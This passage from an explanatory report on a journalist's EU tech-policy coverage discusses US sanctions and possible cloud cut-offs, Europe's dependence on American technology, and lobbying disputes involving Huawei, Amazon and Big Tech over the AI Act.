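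There are also small-scale precedents. American presidents can use sanctions to forbid companies from serving particular people or organisations. In May 2025 Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, lost access to his Microsoft email after the US sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court itself. In June 2026 Virkkunen insisted that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" after the US cut access to AI, according to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). The cut shows that Washington is willing to restrict its allies' access to technology, although losing a new AI model is much less disruptive than losing the servers that a hospital already runs on.

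The main argument against a general cut-off is that it would harm the United States. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would lose one of their largest markets, probably for good, since few European customers would trust them again. American companies with operations in Europe use the same services and would suffer too. The providers would also have strong reasons to go to court, and Microsoft promised in April 2025 to contest any order to suspend its European cloud operations.

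The US therefore seems very unlikely to cut off all of Europe, and much more likely to restrict particular people, institutions or products. The threat of a wider cut-off could still influence European decisions, even if it is never carried out. A government that fears losing its cloud services may be less willing to fine an American AI company, even though AI rules are not the direct target.

### How far to reduce dependence

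Pollet's other reporting suggests that Europe is a long way from replacing American technology. In April 2025 he wrote that Ukraine would have to keep using Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, because its European competitor Eutelsat couldn't quickly take over the army's communications. In June he and a colleague reported that a new EU strategy would disappoint people who hoped to give up American technology soon, because it emphasised cooperation. This was apparently the strategy that *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the International Digital Strategy* presented as a joint vision for the EU's digital relations with the rest of the world.

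On 23 October 2025, as EU leaders met in Brussels, Pollet reported that they were concealing a disagreement about how far to go. France and Germany had not yet agreed, although they were due to hold a joint technology summit in Berlin the following month. He had covered a similar disagreement in France in 2022, over whether using American cloud technology could count as sovereignty.

The question was still open a year later. *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026) reported that Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a joint statement in November 2026 on relying too heavily on a few providers for critical digital services. The same month, *Is the European Union getting real about ending tech dependence?* (The Irish Times, 2026) argued that Brussels was moving in the right direction but could push national governments further. Those governments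 decide much of what the public sector buys, so a European strategy achieves little if their ministries keep renewing American contracts.

### Huawei, Amazon and lobbying over AI

Pollet covered two lobbying disputes in 2025, neither of them about AI rules. One involved the Chinese company Huawei. In March, he and three colleagues reported that Belgian prosecutors were investigating whether Huawei had paid bribes for a 2021 letter about 5G networks, signed by eight MEPs, that defended its interests. In April, he reported that the company had dismissed two employees and suspended a third over their alleged involvement.

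The Amazon dispute was about working conditions in warehouses. Members of the European Parliament's employment committee felt that the company had repeatedly snubbed them, and Parliament had already withdrawn Amazon lobbyists' access badges in 2024. In July 2025 Pollet reported that Parliament was considering a wider ban on every interest group tied to Amazon. The ban could have covered DigitalEurope, CCIA Europe and ITI, which also represent many other technology companies. These groups lobby on AI as well, so the ban could have made it harder for those companies to argue their case on the AI Act.

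Pollet doesn't appear to have written about lobbying over the AI Act itself, but others have. In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies, particularly American ones, of lobbying the Commission to weaken the code of practice. The groups said the companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" from early in the drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*.

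Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million to influence EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, part of a series on lobbying by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power. The figure covers all technology rules and does not include a separate amount for the AI Act or measure what the companies gained from their spending.
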